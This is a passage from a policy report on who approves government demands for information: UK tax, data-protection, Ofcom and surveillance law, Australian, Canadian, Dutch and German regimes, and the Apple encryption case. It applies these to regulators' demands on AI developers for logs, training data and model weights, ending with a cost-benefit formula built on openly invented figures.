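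HMRC had also considered dropping tribunal approval for all notices to third parties. Almost everyone who responded to its consultation opposed the idea, and many doubted that internal checks could replace the tribunal. LITRG, which campaigns for taxpayers on low incomes, recommended in *Amending HMRC's Civil Information Powers* (2018) limiting any change to cases where the UK would otherwise miss the international standard. The government limited the change to financial institutions but not to foreign requests, saying that UK law and some treaties required it to obtain information in the same way for domestic and foreign cases.

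The 12 months covered the whole time taken to reply, including the wait for a tribunal. HMRC had already more than doubled the staff who handled these requests and worked with the Ministry of Justice to get earlier hearing dates, and it expected little from further improvements. Still, Utah's on-call judges answer warrant applications within minutes, so a long wait for a hearing results at least partly from how a government funds and organises the tribunal.

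The act relies mainly on an authorised officer instead of the tribunal. This officer, a trained HMRC employee with no personal involvement in the case, must approve every notice. The notice must concern a known taxpayer, and the officer must reasonably believe that the bank could answer without onerous work. HMRC must tell the taxpayer why it wants the information, unless the tribunal agrees that doing so could undermine the collection of tax. A bank can appeal against a penalty but not against the notice itself. It can challenge the notice only through judicial review, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is often costly.

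### What happened to the numbers

The government expected the notices to have a "negligible impact" on about 20 financial institutions, according to Sharpe (2023). HMRC had asked the tribunal to approve only 215 third-party notices in 2016–17. The tribunal approved 426 notices in 2019–20, including those sent to recipients other than banks, according to CMS's *HMRC reverse position on collecting customer IP data from financial institutions*. The table gives later figures from HMRC and from Taxation's *Sharp rise in HMRC's use of financial institution notices*.

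| Period | Notices to financial institutions | Share for HMRC's own purposes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to March 2022 | 355 | 60% |
| 2022–23 | 647 | 80% |
| 2023–24 | 1,143 | 80.3% |
| 2024–25 | 1,307 | 86.8% |

Parliament removed the need for tribunal approval so that the UK could answer foreign governments' requests faster, but by 2024–25 only 173 of the notices related to such requests. HMRC's *Report on HM Revenue and Customs Financial Institution Notice powers* (2026) attributes the growth in notices mostly to taxpayers who ignored earlier notices, cases involving several banks, and more compliance staff who knew about the power. It also notes that HMRC made 316,000 compliance checks that year. These explanations are reasonable, and the growth is not evidence that any particular notice was wrong. But officers now had an easier way to get the same information, and respondents to the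 consultation had predicted that officers would use it more.

Replies to foreign requests got faster, averaging 116 days in 2024–25. That average covers only the 102 requests that arrived and led to a notice within the same year, so it leaves out some slower requests, but the drop from 12 months is too large to be explained by this alone.

The authorised officers seem to scrutinise applications before approving them. They formally rejected 208 in 2024–25, or about 14% of those they decided, while Utah judges rejected 7% of warrant applications at the first attempt. HMRC doesn't publish the reasons, so many of the officers' rejections may have concerned paperwork.

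An internal reviewer is less likely than a tribunal to question how far the power should extend. Tax Journal's *The second annual report on HMRC's use of financial* reports that HMRC has come to use the notices for location data and for information about banks' own employees, neither of which the original consultation considered. HMRC argues in its defence that the statute refers to "taxpayers", not customers. A tribunal might have accepted that argument, but HMRC would have had to make it to someone outside the organisation before using the notices in this way.

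Banks have made no formal complaints, and the High Court refused the only application for judicial review. This is weak evidence that the notices are sound because, like the telephone companies that received the FBI's exigent letters, banks lose little by handing over a customer's records.

Removing tribunal approval in one area can also make it easier to remove in another. In a later consultation on access to tax advisers' files, most respondents supported dropping the approval requirement so that HMRC could act faster, according to Ross Martin's *Consultation approves strengthening HMRC powers on non compliance*.

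### Appeals against the Information Commissioner and Ofcom

Two British regulators with some power over AI companies have never needed a tribunal's approval to demand information. One is the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law and can send a company an information notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can look at the facts afresh, and normally doesn't have to answer until the appeal ends. In urgent cases, the Commissioner can demand a reply after as little as 24 hours, although the company can ask a court to lift the urgent deadline.

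This deals with the argument about speed better than the tax reform did, because it makes the quick route an exception that the regulator has to justify. The Commissioner's office was monitoring the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A notice could cover logs that contain customers' conversations, but the Commissioner would struggle to justify demanding code unrelated to personal data.

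Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a company cannot appeal to a tribunal against an information notice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. It can appeal to the Upper Tribunal only after Ofcom has found that the company broke the law, or has fined it. The tribunal considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it made the best decision. A company that considers a notice too broad must therefore seek judicial review, or refuse to comply and risk a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

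As an alternative to copying files, the act allows Ofcom to require a company to let Ofcom staff watch remotely, in real time, how its systems and algorithms work. With a similar power over AI developers, a regulator could answer some questions about a model without moving its weights.

Both regulators need more approval to search a building. Ofcom's officials can inspect business premises after giving seven days' notice, but they generally need a magistrate's warrant to arrive unannounced or to overcome a refusal. The Information Commissioner needs a warrant from a judge. In March 2018 the Commissioner announced that she would seek one for the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook users. A judge granted it four days later and her officials went in that night, but the announcement had already warned the company. Here too,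 a duty to preserve evidence would make such a delay less risky.

### 4chan and the limits of a British order

Approving a demand achieves little if the company is beyond the regulator's reach. In *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that British fraud investigators could not compel an American company to produce documents it held abroad, because Parliament had not clearly given them that power. The Online Safety Act expressly covers foreign services with many British users, but Ofcom has found that this is not enough to bring them within its reach.

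Ofcom emailed binding information notices to 4chan, an American discussion forum, in spring 2025. About 7% of the forum's visitors were in the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void And Will Make Excellent Hamster* (2026). 4chan did not answer, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each further day without a response, up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that the daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000. Ofcom later fined 4chan another £520,000 for other breaches, including the lack of age checks, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026).

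The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing among other things that its emailed notices were invalid and its demands violated the US Constitution. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom had immunity as part of a foreign state, but said it would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the forums could defend themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*.

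A month later Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover some fines if foreign courts got in the way. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, quotes the remark in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. By then companies had paid two of the eleven fines under the act, according to a political news site quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing.

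Approval by a tribunal might help a regulator that needs an American court's cooperation, though it would not have made 4chan answer. US judges can order a company to produce documents for a foreign legal proceeding, and in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004) the US Supreme Court held that this could include a European Commission investigation. Judges can also refuse, as the trial judge in that case later did. A request backed by an independent tribunal's reasons would probably stand a better chance than an emailed notice from a regulator.

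OpenAI and Anthropic have British offices and customers, so a fine would be much harder for them to ignore. A foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no staff or bank account in the UK would be in 4chan's position.

### Australia's proposal for a technical tribunal

The strongest official case for sending technical demands to a tribunal comes from Australia. A 2018 law lets police and intelligence agencies order communications companies to help them access data. Agency heads issue technical assistance notices, which require help that a company can already give. The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the communications minister, approves technical capability notices, which require a company to build something new. Companies must keep the notices secret, which may explain why the National Law Review found so little discussion of them.

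James Renwick, then Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, reviewed the law in 2020. His report, *Trust But Verify: A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, accepted that nearly all the powers were necessary but opposed letting the people who wanted the help approve the orders. He proposed that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could protect classified and commercial secrets, approve both kinds of notice. A retired judge with technical advisers would join the tribunal as Investigatory Powers Commissioner and help decide on notices. The tribunal could then rule independently on questions such as whether a notice would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that could endanger other users' security.

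An authoriser would face a similar question over model weights, where the main danger also depends on technical facts and falls partly on people outside the dispute. A weakness of the design is that the commissioner would also have monitored how the regime worked, and so would have reviewed decisions that the same office had helped to make.

The government argued that existing conditions and oversight worked well enough, and that the notices gave agencies only technical access, since agencies still needed a warrant to read anyone's messages. Renwick rejected this distinction. He thought the digital world needed more safeguards than the physical one because intrusions there have wider and less predictable effects. Almost every submission from outside government had supported independent authorisation.

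In December 2021 the parliamentary intelligence committee (PJCIS) recommended keeping the powers with extra safeguards, making 29 recommendations in its *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*. Parliament did not move the notices to a tribunal, and agency heads and the Attorney-General kept their roles. In 2024 Australia replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

### Who would approve a demand in the UK

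The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only because developers let it. It "is not a regulator" and has no statutory right to see a model or learn about an incident, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister did not commit to this (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

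The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also thinks companies should know what "right of challenge" they have, which suggests an appeal after a decision more than approval before it.

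Separating the institute from the regulator could provide a check without a tribunal. If the institute wanted a model's weights, it would have to persuade the regulator to demand them. The regulator would still be part of the executive, but it would not be the body that wanted to run the tests.

Parliament's human rights committee prefers a single independent statutory body that can impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill introduced by the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, to ban superintelligent AI and monitor its precursors, though private members' bills rarely become law. By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should be independent but should not regulate. Developers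 might well be less open with testers who could also punish them.

The government has moved furthest through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought amendments in the House of Lords on statutory powers for the institute. On 19 October ministers tabled their own amendment to help them understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November.

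Smith (2026) criticises the government's clause and gives the fullest account of it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. According to Smith, the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, and politicians could impose sanctions. A developer could be covered by the law because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith's main worry is that companies will respond by withholding models from a country that has no general-purpose developer of its own.

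On that account, the executive would approve its own demands, and regulations would settle most of the detail. The bill builds on cybersecurity rules from 2018 that let companies appeal to the First-tier Tribunal against enforcement notices and fines, but not against information requests. If ministers copied that model for AI, a developer that thought a demand was excessive would have to seek judicial review, or refuse and wait to be penalised.

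## Approval by both a minister and an independent commissioner

British ministers may soon be able to inspect AI companies on their own authority, but they need independent approval to tap a telephone. For the most intrusive surveillance, a minister decides to issue a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then decides whether to approve it. Officials call this the "double lock". Parliament put it into law in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, as a compromise after a 2015 dispute over whether ministers or judges should sign warrants.

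The Act has produced years of published figures on double approval, and one part of it binds companies directly. However, it does not let anyone demand model weights or training records.

### From application to approval

The agency, such as MI5 or a police force, explains in a written application whom it wants to watch and why. The Secretary of State must consider the warrant proportionate and necessary for national security, for fighting serious crime or, in some cases, for the country's economic well-being. The minister must also be satisfied that the agency has arrangements to protect the material. For some police hacking warrants, a chief constable takes the minister's place.

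The commissioner then reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The Act requires commissioners to apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" in judicial review. Judges ordinarily check only that a decision was lawful and rational, but in human rights cases they examine it more closely and assess proportionality for themselves. The wording therefore allowed either a light or a searching review.

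The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which employs the commissioners, chose the more searching kind of review. It said it published a notice of its approach to be open about how commissioners would decide (IPCO, 2018). Computer Weekly reported that the notice went further than many commentators had expected because it let commissioners challenge a minister's view of what was necessary and proportionate.

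The Act does not tell the commissioner to review the arrangements for protecting the material. The minister alone decides whether they are adequate, and IPCO's inspectors check them later. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner was still criticising outdated IT systems for intercepted material and the lack of a coherent plan to replace them. A commissioner can therefore approve a well-reasoned warrant for material that will go into a system IPCO has criticised. If Parliament copied the Act for model weights, it would need to add security to what the commissioner reviews.

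A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide instead. Nobody can appeal an approval, because the person under surveillance doesn't know about the warrant. Someone who suspects surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but usually has little evidence.

### Urgent warrants

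If the minister thinks the need is urgent, the warrant can take effect before a commissioner sees it. A commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after the minister issued it, so an agency could use a warrant issued on a Friday without that approval until the following Wednesday. In 2020 the government temporarily extended the deadline to the ninth working day.

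If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected, or limit how it uses the material. The minister can ask the head of the office to review an order about the material, but not the refusal. Anything the agency did before the warrant lapsed remains lawful.

Agencies use this procedure fairly often. According to IPCO, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants in 2024 were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants for hacking particular devices or networks (almost one in five). IPCO does not report how many of the urgent warrants commissioners later refused.

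The urgent procedure answers the objection that a second approver would be too slow in an emergency. It would work better for incident logs, which an agency can delete, than for weights, which may already have leaked.

### Thirteen refusals in a year

Judicial Commissioners refused 13 submissions in 2024. The table shows where they fell.

| Type of request, 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Refused |
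|---|---|---|
| Interception of particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking of particular targets | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 |
| Large sets of personal data | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer–client privilege | 144 | 3 |

Commissioners refused about one in 680 warrants for interception and hacking of particular targets. They also asked the applicant for more information in 93 cases, a little over 1% of everything they considered. Most of these were approved after the applicant explained or rewrote the request.

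IPCO staff, who are not judges, decide most police requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom but not what they said. No minister is involved. In 2024 the staff made 320,539 decisions. They rejected 65 applications outright and returned 29,129, or 9%, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary.

The staff may return more applications because police officers write them in large numbers, while government lawyers and a minister will usually have read a warrant before a commissioner does. The difference may also arise because the staff decide for themselves whether the data is necessary, while a commissioner reviews someone else's conclusion that it is. How much each reason contributes can't be determined from the figures.

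### Notices that bind companies

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Secretary of State can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help carry out future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself, and can cover its activities outside the UK. The government still needs a warrant to get anyone's data. A chatbot provider might fall within the Act's broad definition of a telecommunications operator, but a notice could concern only its users' communications, not its weights.

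The minister must first consult the company and consider the number of users, the cost and whether the demand is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews whether the demand is necessary and proportionate, as with a warrant. Section 254 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* does not require the commissioner to hear from the company, so the company's objections may reach the commissioner only through the minister's papers.

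A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister, and does not have to obey the disputed part during the review. The minister must consult a commissioner and the Technical Advisory Board, which includes members from industry and the agencies. The commissioner and the Board must each let the company put its case. If the minister wants to keep or change the notice, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve that decision. Since 2024, the company has also had to avoid making changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help. A law on AI disclosure could borrow this rule.

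Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The minister can enforce both the notice and the secrecy in court. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it. IPCO's table of approvals and refusals for 2024 has no row for technical capability notices, so the public cannot tell how many notices commissioners approved that year, or whether they refused any.

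### The Apple case

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served such a notice on Apple. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, a setting that stores the encryption keys for a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that month.

Apple then challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case to stay secret. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), writing that a hearing without any public notice would be "a truly extraordinary step". They also rejected the claim that publishing the parties' names and the subject of the case would damage national security, even though the law required them to give great weight to the government's view of such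 risks.

The tribunal still had to plan a trial about a notice that the government would neither confirm nor deny. It decided to hear as much as possible in public on "assumed facts", as Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* explains. Lawyers could then argue about the notice without anyone admitting that it was real. The assumed notice covered iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*.

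American politicians objected to the UK's demand, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop it. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). If the press reports are right, American pressure did more to change the first notice than the commissioner who had to approve it.

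On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about it. The government had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, but had forbidden the company to discuss the matter further with Congress. Nine months earlier, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had let the Home Office refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about the notice.

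The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents are still secret. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. If the current notice dates from September 2025, it will lapse in September 2027 unless the minister renews it. The government could also withdraw it or settle the case, as the FTC did with Media Matters.

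The judges can hear two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public. One is whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and the other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. A commissioner must have approved the notice, since the Act requires it, but nothing public shows how the commissioner dealt with either question. Apple may yet lose on both, but approval by a minister and a commissioner did not settle these basic questions about the government's legal power. Apple also needed a tribunal and almost two years to get the notice's existence confirmed.

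### Canada, the Netherlands and Germany

Three other countries also require a second, independent approval for some intelligence work, but they ask the second body different questions.

| Country | First decision | Second decision | What the second body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Secretary of State, or a police chief for some hacking | Judicial Commissioner | Whether the conclusions on necessity and proportionality withstand judicial review |
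| Canada | Minister | Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable |
| Netherlands | Minister | TIB, a commission of three, at least two of them experienced judges | Whether the minister's permission is lawful |
| Germany | Head of the foreign intelligence service | Independent Control Council | Whether the order is lawful |

Canada's commissioner can refuse an activity if the minister's written reasons do not explain why it is necessary, even if a better explanation might have existed. The commissioner can also approve part of an authorisation and refuse the rest, so a minister has less reason to hide a doubtful activity among sound ones. Partial approval would also suit a demand for both incident logs and source code from an AI developer.

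Many of the Canadian authorisations last a year and cover a whole programme of collecting foreign intelligence or protecting networks. The commissioner therefore makes a small number of long decisions, while British commissioners make thousands of short ones. In an emergency, the defence minister can act without the commissioner for up to five days. The commissioner sends an annual report to the prime minister, who passes it to Parliament. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026), which covers 2025, went to the prime minister on 31 March.

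The Dutch TIB began work in May 2018. It makes binding decisions on whether the minister's permission to use powers such as hacking or cable interception is lawful. In its first year it found roughly one request in twenty unlawful, many times the British refusal rate. The TIB's stricter test may explain only part of the difference, because the law was new and the agencies were still learning what an application needed.

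The agencies complained that the TIB's checks were too slow and rigid for investigating foreign hackers, who change servers often. The government proposed a temporary law for these investigations, and the TIB's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in protest in 2022. The law took effect in July 2024. It moved some checks from the TIB to a supervisor that watches operations while they run, and let the government appeal to the country's highest administrative court. So an authorising body that often refuses can lose some of its power. Giving the government a right of appeal from the start might have relieved some of that pressure.

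Germany created its council because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the foreign intelligence service, the BND, and that an independent body working like a court had to control that surveillance. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had brought the case. The council started in January 2022. Its six members come mainly from the highest federal courts, and a parliamentary panel elects each of them to a single twelve-year term. The head of the BND orders the surveillance, and the council checks that the order is lawful before the BND carries it out. The council reports mainly to the same panel, which meets in secret, so outsiders know much less about the council's refusals than about IPCO's.

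### What the European courts require

In *Big Brother Watch* (May 2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception needs approval independent of the executive, but not necessarily by a judge. It also said checks were needed at every later stage, which it called "end-to-end safeguards". Campaign groups and journalists had brought the case against the system that came before the 2016 Act.

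Besides the lack of independent approval, the Court found that warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms analysts would use, and that nobody had to approve the use of terms linked to particular people. It also found too little protection for journalists, so a British order in 2024 required a commissioner's approval before an analyst searches bulk material for confidential journalistic information. Commissioners gave eight such approvals that year.

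In a similar case, *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), the EU's Court of Justice held in March 2021 that a court or independent administrative body must approve police access to telephone records in advance, except in urgent cases. The approver must be a third party with no role in the investigation and no side in the case. An Estonian court had convicted a woman of theft and other offences, partly using records that the public prosecutor's office had allowed police to obtain. Estonian prosecutors did not qualify as independent, even though the law required them to act objectively, because they directed investigations and then argued for conviction.

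An AI regulator that approves its own demands would fail that test, as would a minister who approves a demand from their own department. But the test does not automatically apply to demands for a company's own records, for three reasons.

The rulings protect private life and communications. The Court in *Prokuratuur* was interpreting an EU directive on privacy in electronic communications, which does not cover a developer's weights or training code. A developer would have to rely mainly on its property rights, or on the weaker privacy protection that European judges give to business premises.

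The courts required independent approval partly because interception is secret. People can't object to interception they don't know about, so someone independent must review it first. A developer normally knows about a demand for disclosure and can challenge it in court, as Deutsche Bahn did after it was inspected.

Finally, *Prokuratuur* does not bind British courts because it came after the UK had left the EU. *Big Brother Watch* binds the UK but not the EU's own institutions, and American courts apply neither ruling.

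The rulings can still matter for incident data. If a regulator demands logs full of customers' conversations, the customers, like the woman in Estonia, may have no chance to object beforehand. A court might then require independent approval for the conversations, even if the regulator could demand the developer's own reports without it.

### Is the second approval a formality?

Critics of the British system argue that a commissioner who reviews a minister's decision, hears from nobody else and refuses one warrant in hundreds adds little scrutiny. IPCO's figures are consistent with that view, but also with ministers having learned to send only warrants that a judge would accept. The American surveillance court also seemed to approve almost everything until the courts began to publish how often judges changed the drafts. The rough British equivalent, a count of 93 queries, is much lower, though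 commissioners may settle some doubts without recording a query.

The independent commissioner probably influences a warrant most before it reaches her, because the minister's officials have to write reasons that a former judge will read, and the minister can't be sure that a convenient argument will pass. In 2019 commissioners refused several police applications for hacking warrants that covered whole groups of targets, and asked other forces to clarify theirs. The commissioner's office also carried out 393 inspections of the agencies in 2024, and is building a system that will let commissioners flag a warrant for inspectors to follow up. An FTC commissioner who signs a demand has no similar way to learn what became of it.

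The standard of review may matter less than the information the commissioner receives, since even a commissioner who decided for herself whether a warrant was necessary would read the same papers as the minister. A second approver would probably not have helped Carter Page, because the FBI had left important facts out of its applications to surveil him. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that approval by judges did not protect people from secret surveillance, partly because the judges did not see important material or test whether the surveillance was necessary.

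British commissioners have one source of advice that neither the agency nor the minister controls, the Technology Advisory Panel. This group of outside experts, chaired by a computer scientist, advises them on new techniques and less intrusive ways to collect information. According to IPCO, it helped them assess the first technical capability notices in 2018. A similar panel could advise on demands for model weights.

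Commissioners also need to be independent in practice. The prime minister appoints them and can reappoint them for three more years, as happened with three commissioners in 2025 (IPCO, 2025). The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, sets their office's budget. For 2025–26 she allocated £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by almost a third since 2020. The office had already reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

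None of this shows that a commissioner has approved a bad warrant to please a minister. But members of the German council have less to fear from refusing a warrant, because they serve one long term and are chosen by a parliamentary panel. A country that set up a commissioner to review disclosure demands on AI developers could adopt the same arrangements and have its parliament set the commissioner's budget.

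## Matching the approval to the information demanded

British surveillance law requires stricter approval for more intrusive powers. Staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office decide most police requests for phone records, but tapping the same phone requires approval from a minister and a judge. A law on AI disclosure could likewise require stricter approval for demanding a copy of a model's weights than for demanding a short incident report, or it could send every demand to one authorising body.

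Agencies will probably make few demands on AI developers each year, so a single body that saw them all would soon learn what a log or a training record can reveal. It would also stop agencies from choosing the easiest route to approval. HMRC's notices to banks roughly doubled between 2022–23 and 2024–25, once officers no longer needed a tribunal's approval.

Wrongly approving a demand for model weights can do thousands of times more harm than wrongly approving a demand for an incident report. If both went through the same procedure, either reports that could warn other companies of an attack would be delayed, or demands for weights would get too little scrutiny. One body could run a separate procedure for each, so a legislature can choose who approves demands and still vary how much scrutiny each kind gets before the agency serves it.

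### Six demands, from least to most intrusive

The table ranks six things an agency might demand. A demand is improper if it fails any of the tests an approver should apply: legal power, necessity, proportionality and safe keeping.

| Demand | Harm if the demand is improper | Can later review undo it? | Harm of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Small, mostly embarrassment, unless it describes an unfixed flaw | Mostly | High in the first days, while others can still protect themselves |
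| Internal records, such as logs and messages | Moderate: may expose trade secrets, passwords or customers' conversations | Largely, if the agency has not passed them on | High during an attack, otherwise low if the developer must preserve them |
| Training data | Serious: rivals could learn how the developer chose and filtered it | Partly | Usually low |
| Supervised access to a model | Serious if testers misuse it or reveal its weaknesses | Partly | High if the model is already in use and may be dangerous |
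| Inspection of weights on the developer's premises | Severe if someone smuggles out or reconstructs them | Mostly, if nothing leaves the building | As for supervised access |
| A copy of the weights | Possibly catastrophic | No, once they leak | As for supervised access, but testing in place can usually start sooner |

Legislators have mostly settled the least intrusive demand by statute. In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice also promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, as Charnock and colleagues set out. If a judge had to approve each report, this could take up much of that time.

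Summary facts about training can go in the same category. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential national register in which developers would have to fill in an entry before releasing a model and check it twice a year. The entry would record the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount, type and origin of its training data, and a high-level description of its design. A rival could do little with such a summary, and the same questions apply to every developer, so an official does not need to approve them company by company.

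Internal records are harder to classify because the same folder may hold a routine spreadsheet and a customer's medical worries. An agency can often get what it needs from a less detailed version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report how they divide their computing power in normalised or high-level figures, which would still let outsiders see whether a company is speeding up its internal research. They also warn that developers may scrutinise themselves less if they must publish what they find. Confidential demands should discourage self-scrutiny less than publication would, but staff might write fewer internal risk memos if an agency regularly collected all of them.

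Disclosure about training data also comes in degrees, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three. A developer can list the topics it excluded and the hazardous ones it kept, or estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters. The fullest disclosure covers the whole make-up of the data and how the company selected it, and lets evaluators run controlled searches. A search could show whether a dangerous topic had got past the filters without giving the agency the dataset. If an agency obtains the full details improperly, a court can order it to return the files, but officials who have read them will still know the company's methods.

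With supervised access, outsiders can use the model but never get a copy of it. The main dangers are what they learn and what they do with it. Testers often need a version without safeguards, which could help a dishonest tester plan a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can also reveal its size and design. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI nevertheless agreed voluntarily to this kind of testing for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. But the companies could withdraw without METR disclosing it and could redact their non-public information, so they ran less risk than they would under a compulsory order.

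Inspecting the weights on the developer's premises reveals more than testing does. *Expanding External Access* notes that testers who can see a model's internal activity might reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. The European Commission can already demand this level of access by its own decision.

A copy of the weights is the most intrusive thing to demand because the weights leave the developer's control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens published weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy, rather than to uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which a government can find and count. The paper uses this comparison to argue against closing access to models that are already public, but it applies equally to a private model after a leak.

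The order is a starting point, and a demand can rank higher or lower depending on its contents. Disclosing logs of a million customers' conversations could harm more people than a supervised test of a model. A legislature could therefore require independent approval for the conversations in a log but not for its technical part, much as Canada's Intelligence Commissioner can approve only part of an authorisation.

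### A break-even rule

Independent approval before service costs time and money, and on many demands the reviewer will find nothing wrong. It is worth having when

*p* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *H* > *d* × *L* + *c*

The left side is the average harm that prior approval prevents per demand. A share *p* of demands are improper, and the reviewer stops a share *r* of those. Each one stopped would have done harm *H*, but later review could have undone a share *s* of that harm, so only the rest counts as prevented by prior approval. The right side is the average loss that prior approval causes per demand. Every demand, proper or not, waits *d* days at a loss of *L* per day, and the review itself costs *c*.

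The two cases below and their figures are invented. In the first, a regulator wants the logs of an incident while other companies remain exposed to the same flaw. In the second, a regulator wants a copy of a leading closed model's weights so it can test the model for a dangerous ability.

| | Incident logs | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands that are improper (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
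| Share of those a reviewer stops (*r*) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the harm later review can undo (*s*) | 80% | 0% |
| Harm of an improper demand (*H*) | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Delay (*d*) | 10 days | 10 days |
| Loss per day of delay (*L*) | $50,000 | $1 million |
| **Harm prevented per demand** | **$6,000** | **$75 million** |
| **Cost of delay per demand** | **$500,000** | **$10 million** |

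For the logs, prior approval costs more than 80 times what it saves, even without counting the cost of the review. Even a reviewer who caught every improper demand would save only $20,000. If a decision took less than three hours, the delay would cost less than the $6,000 saved, and approval would be worthwhile if the review cost less than the difference.

For the weights, prior approval saves seven and a half times what the delay costs. The *H* of $5 billion is an average, which could reflect one improperly obtained copy in ten leaking and each leak doing $50 billion of damage. At these figures, the reviewer could take up to 75 days before the delay cost more than the review saved. That would leave time to hear the developer and consult an expert, although a legislature would be unwise to allow the full 75 days.

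### How good the reviewer must be

If *r* falls to 3%, the harm prevented falls to $600 for the logs and $7.5 million for the weights. Prior approval of the copy then costs more than it saves, because the delay still costs $10 million. Ignoring the cost of the review, prior approval breaks even when *r* is 4%.

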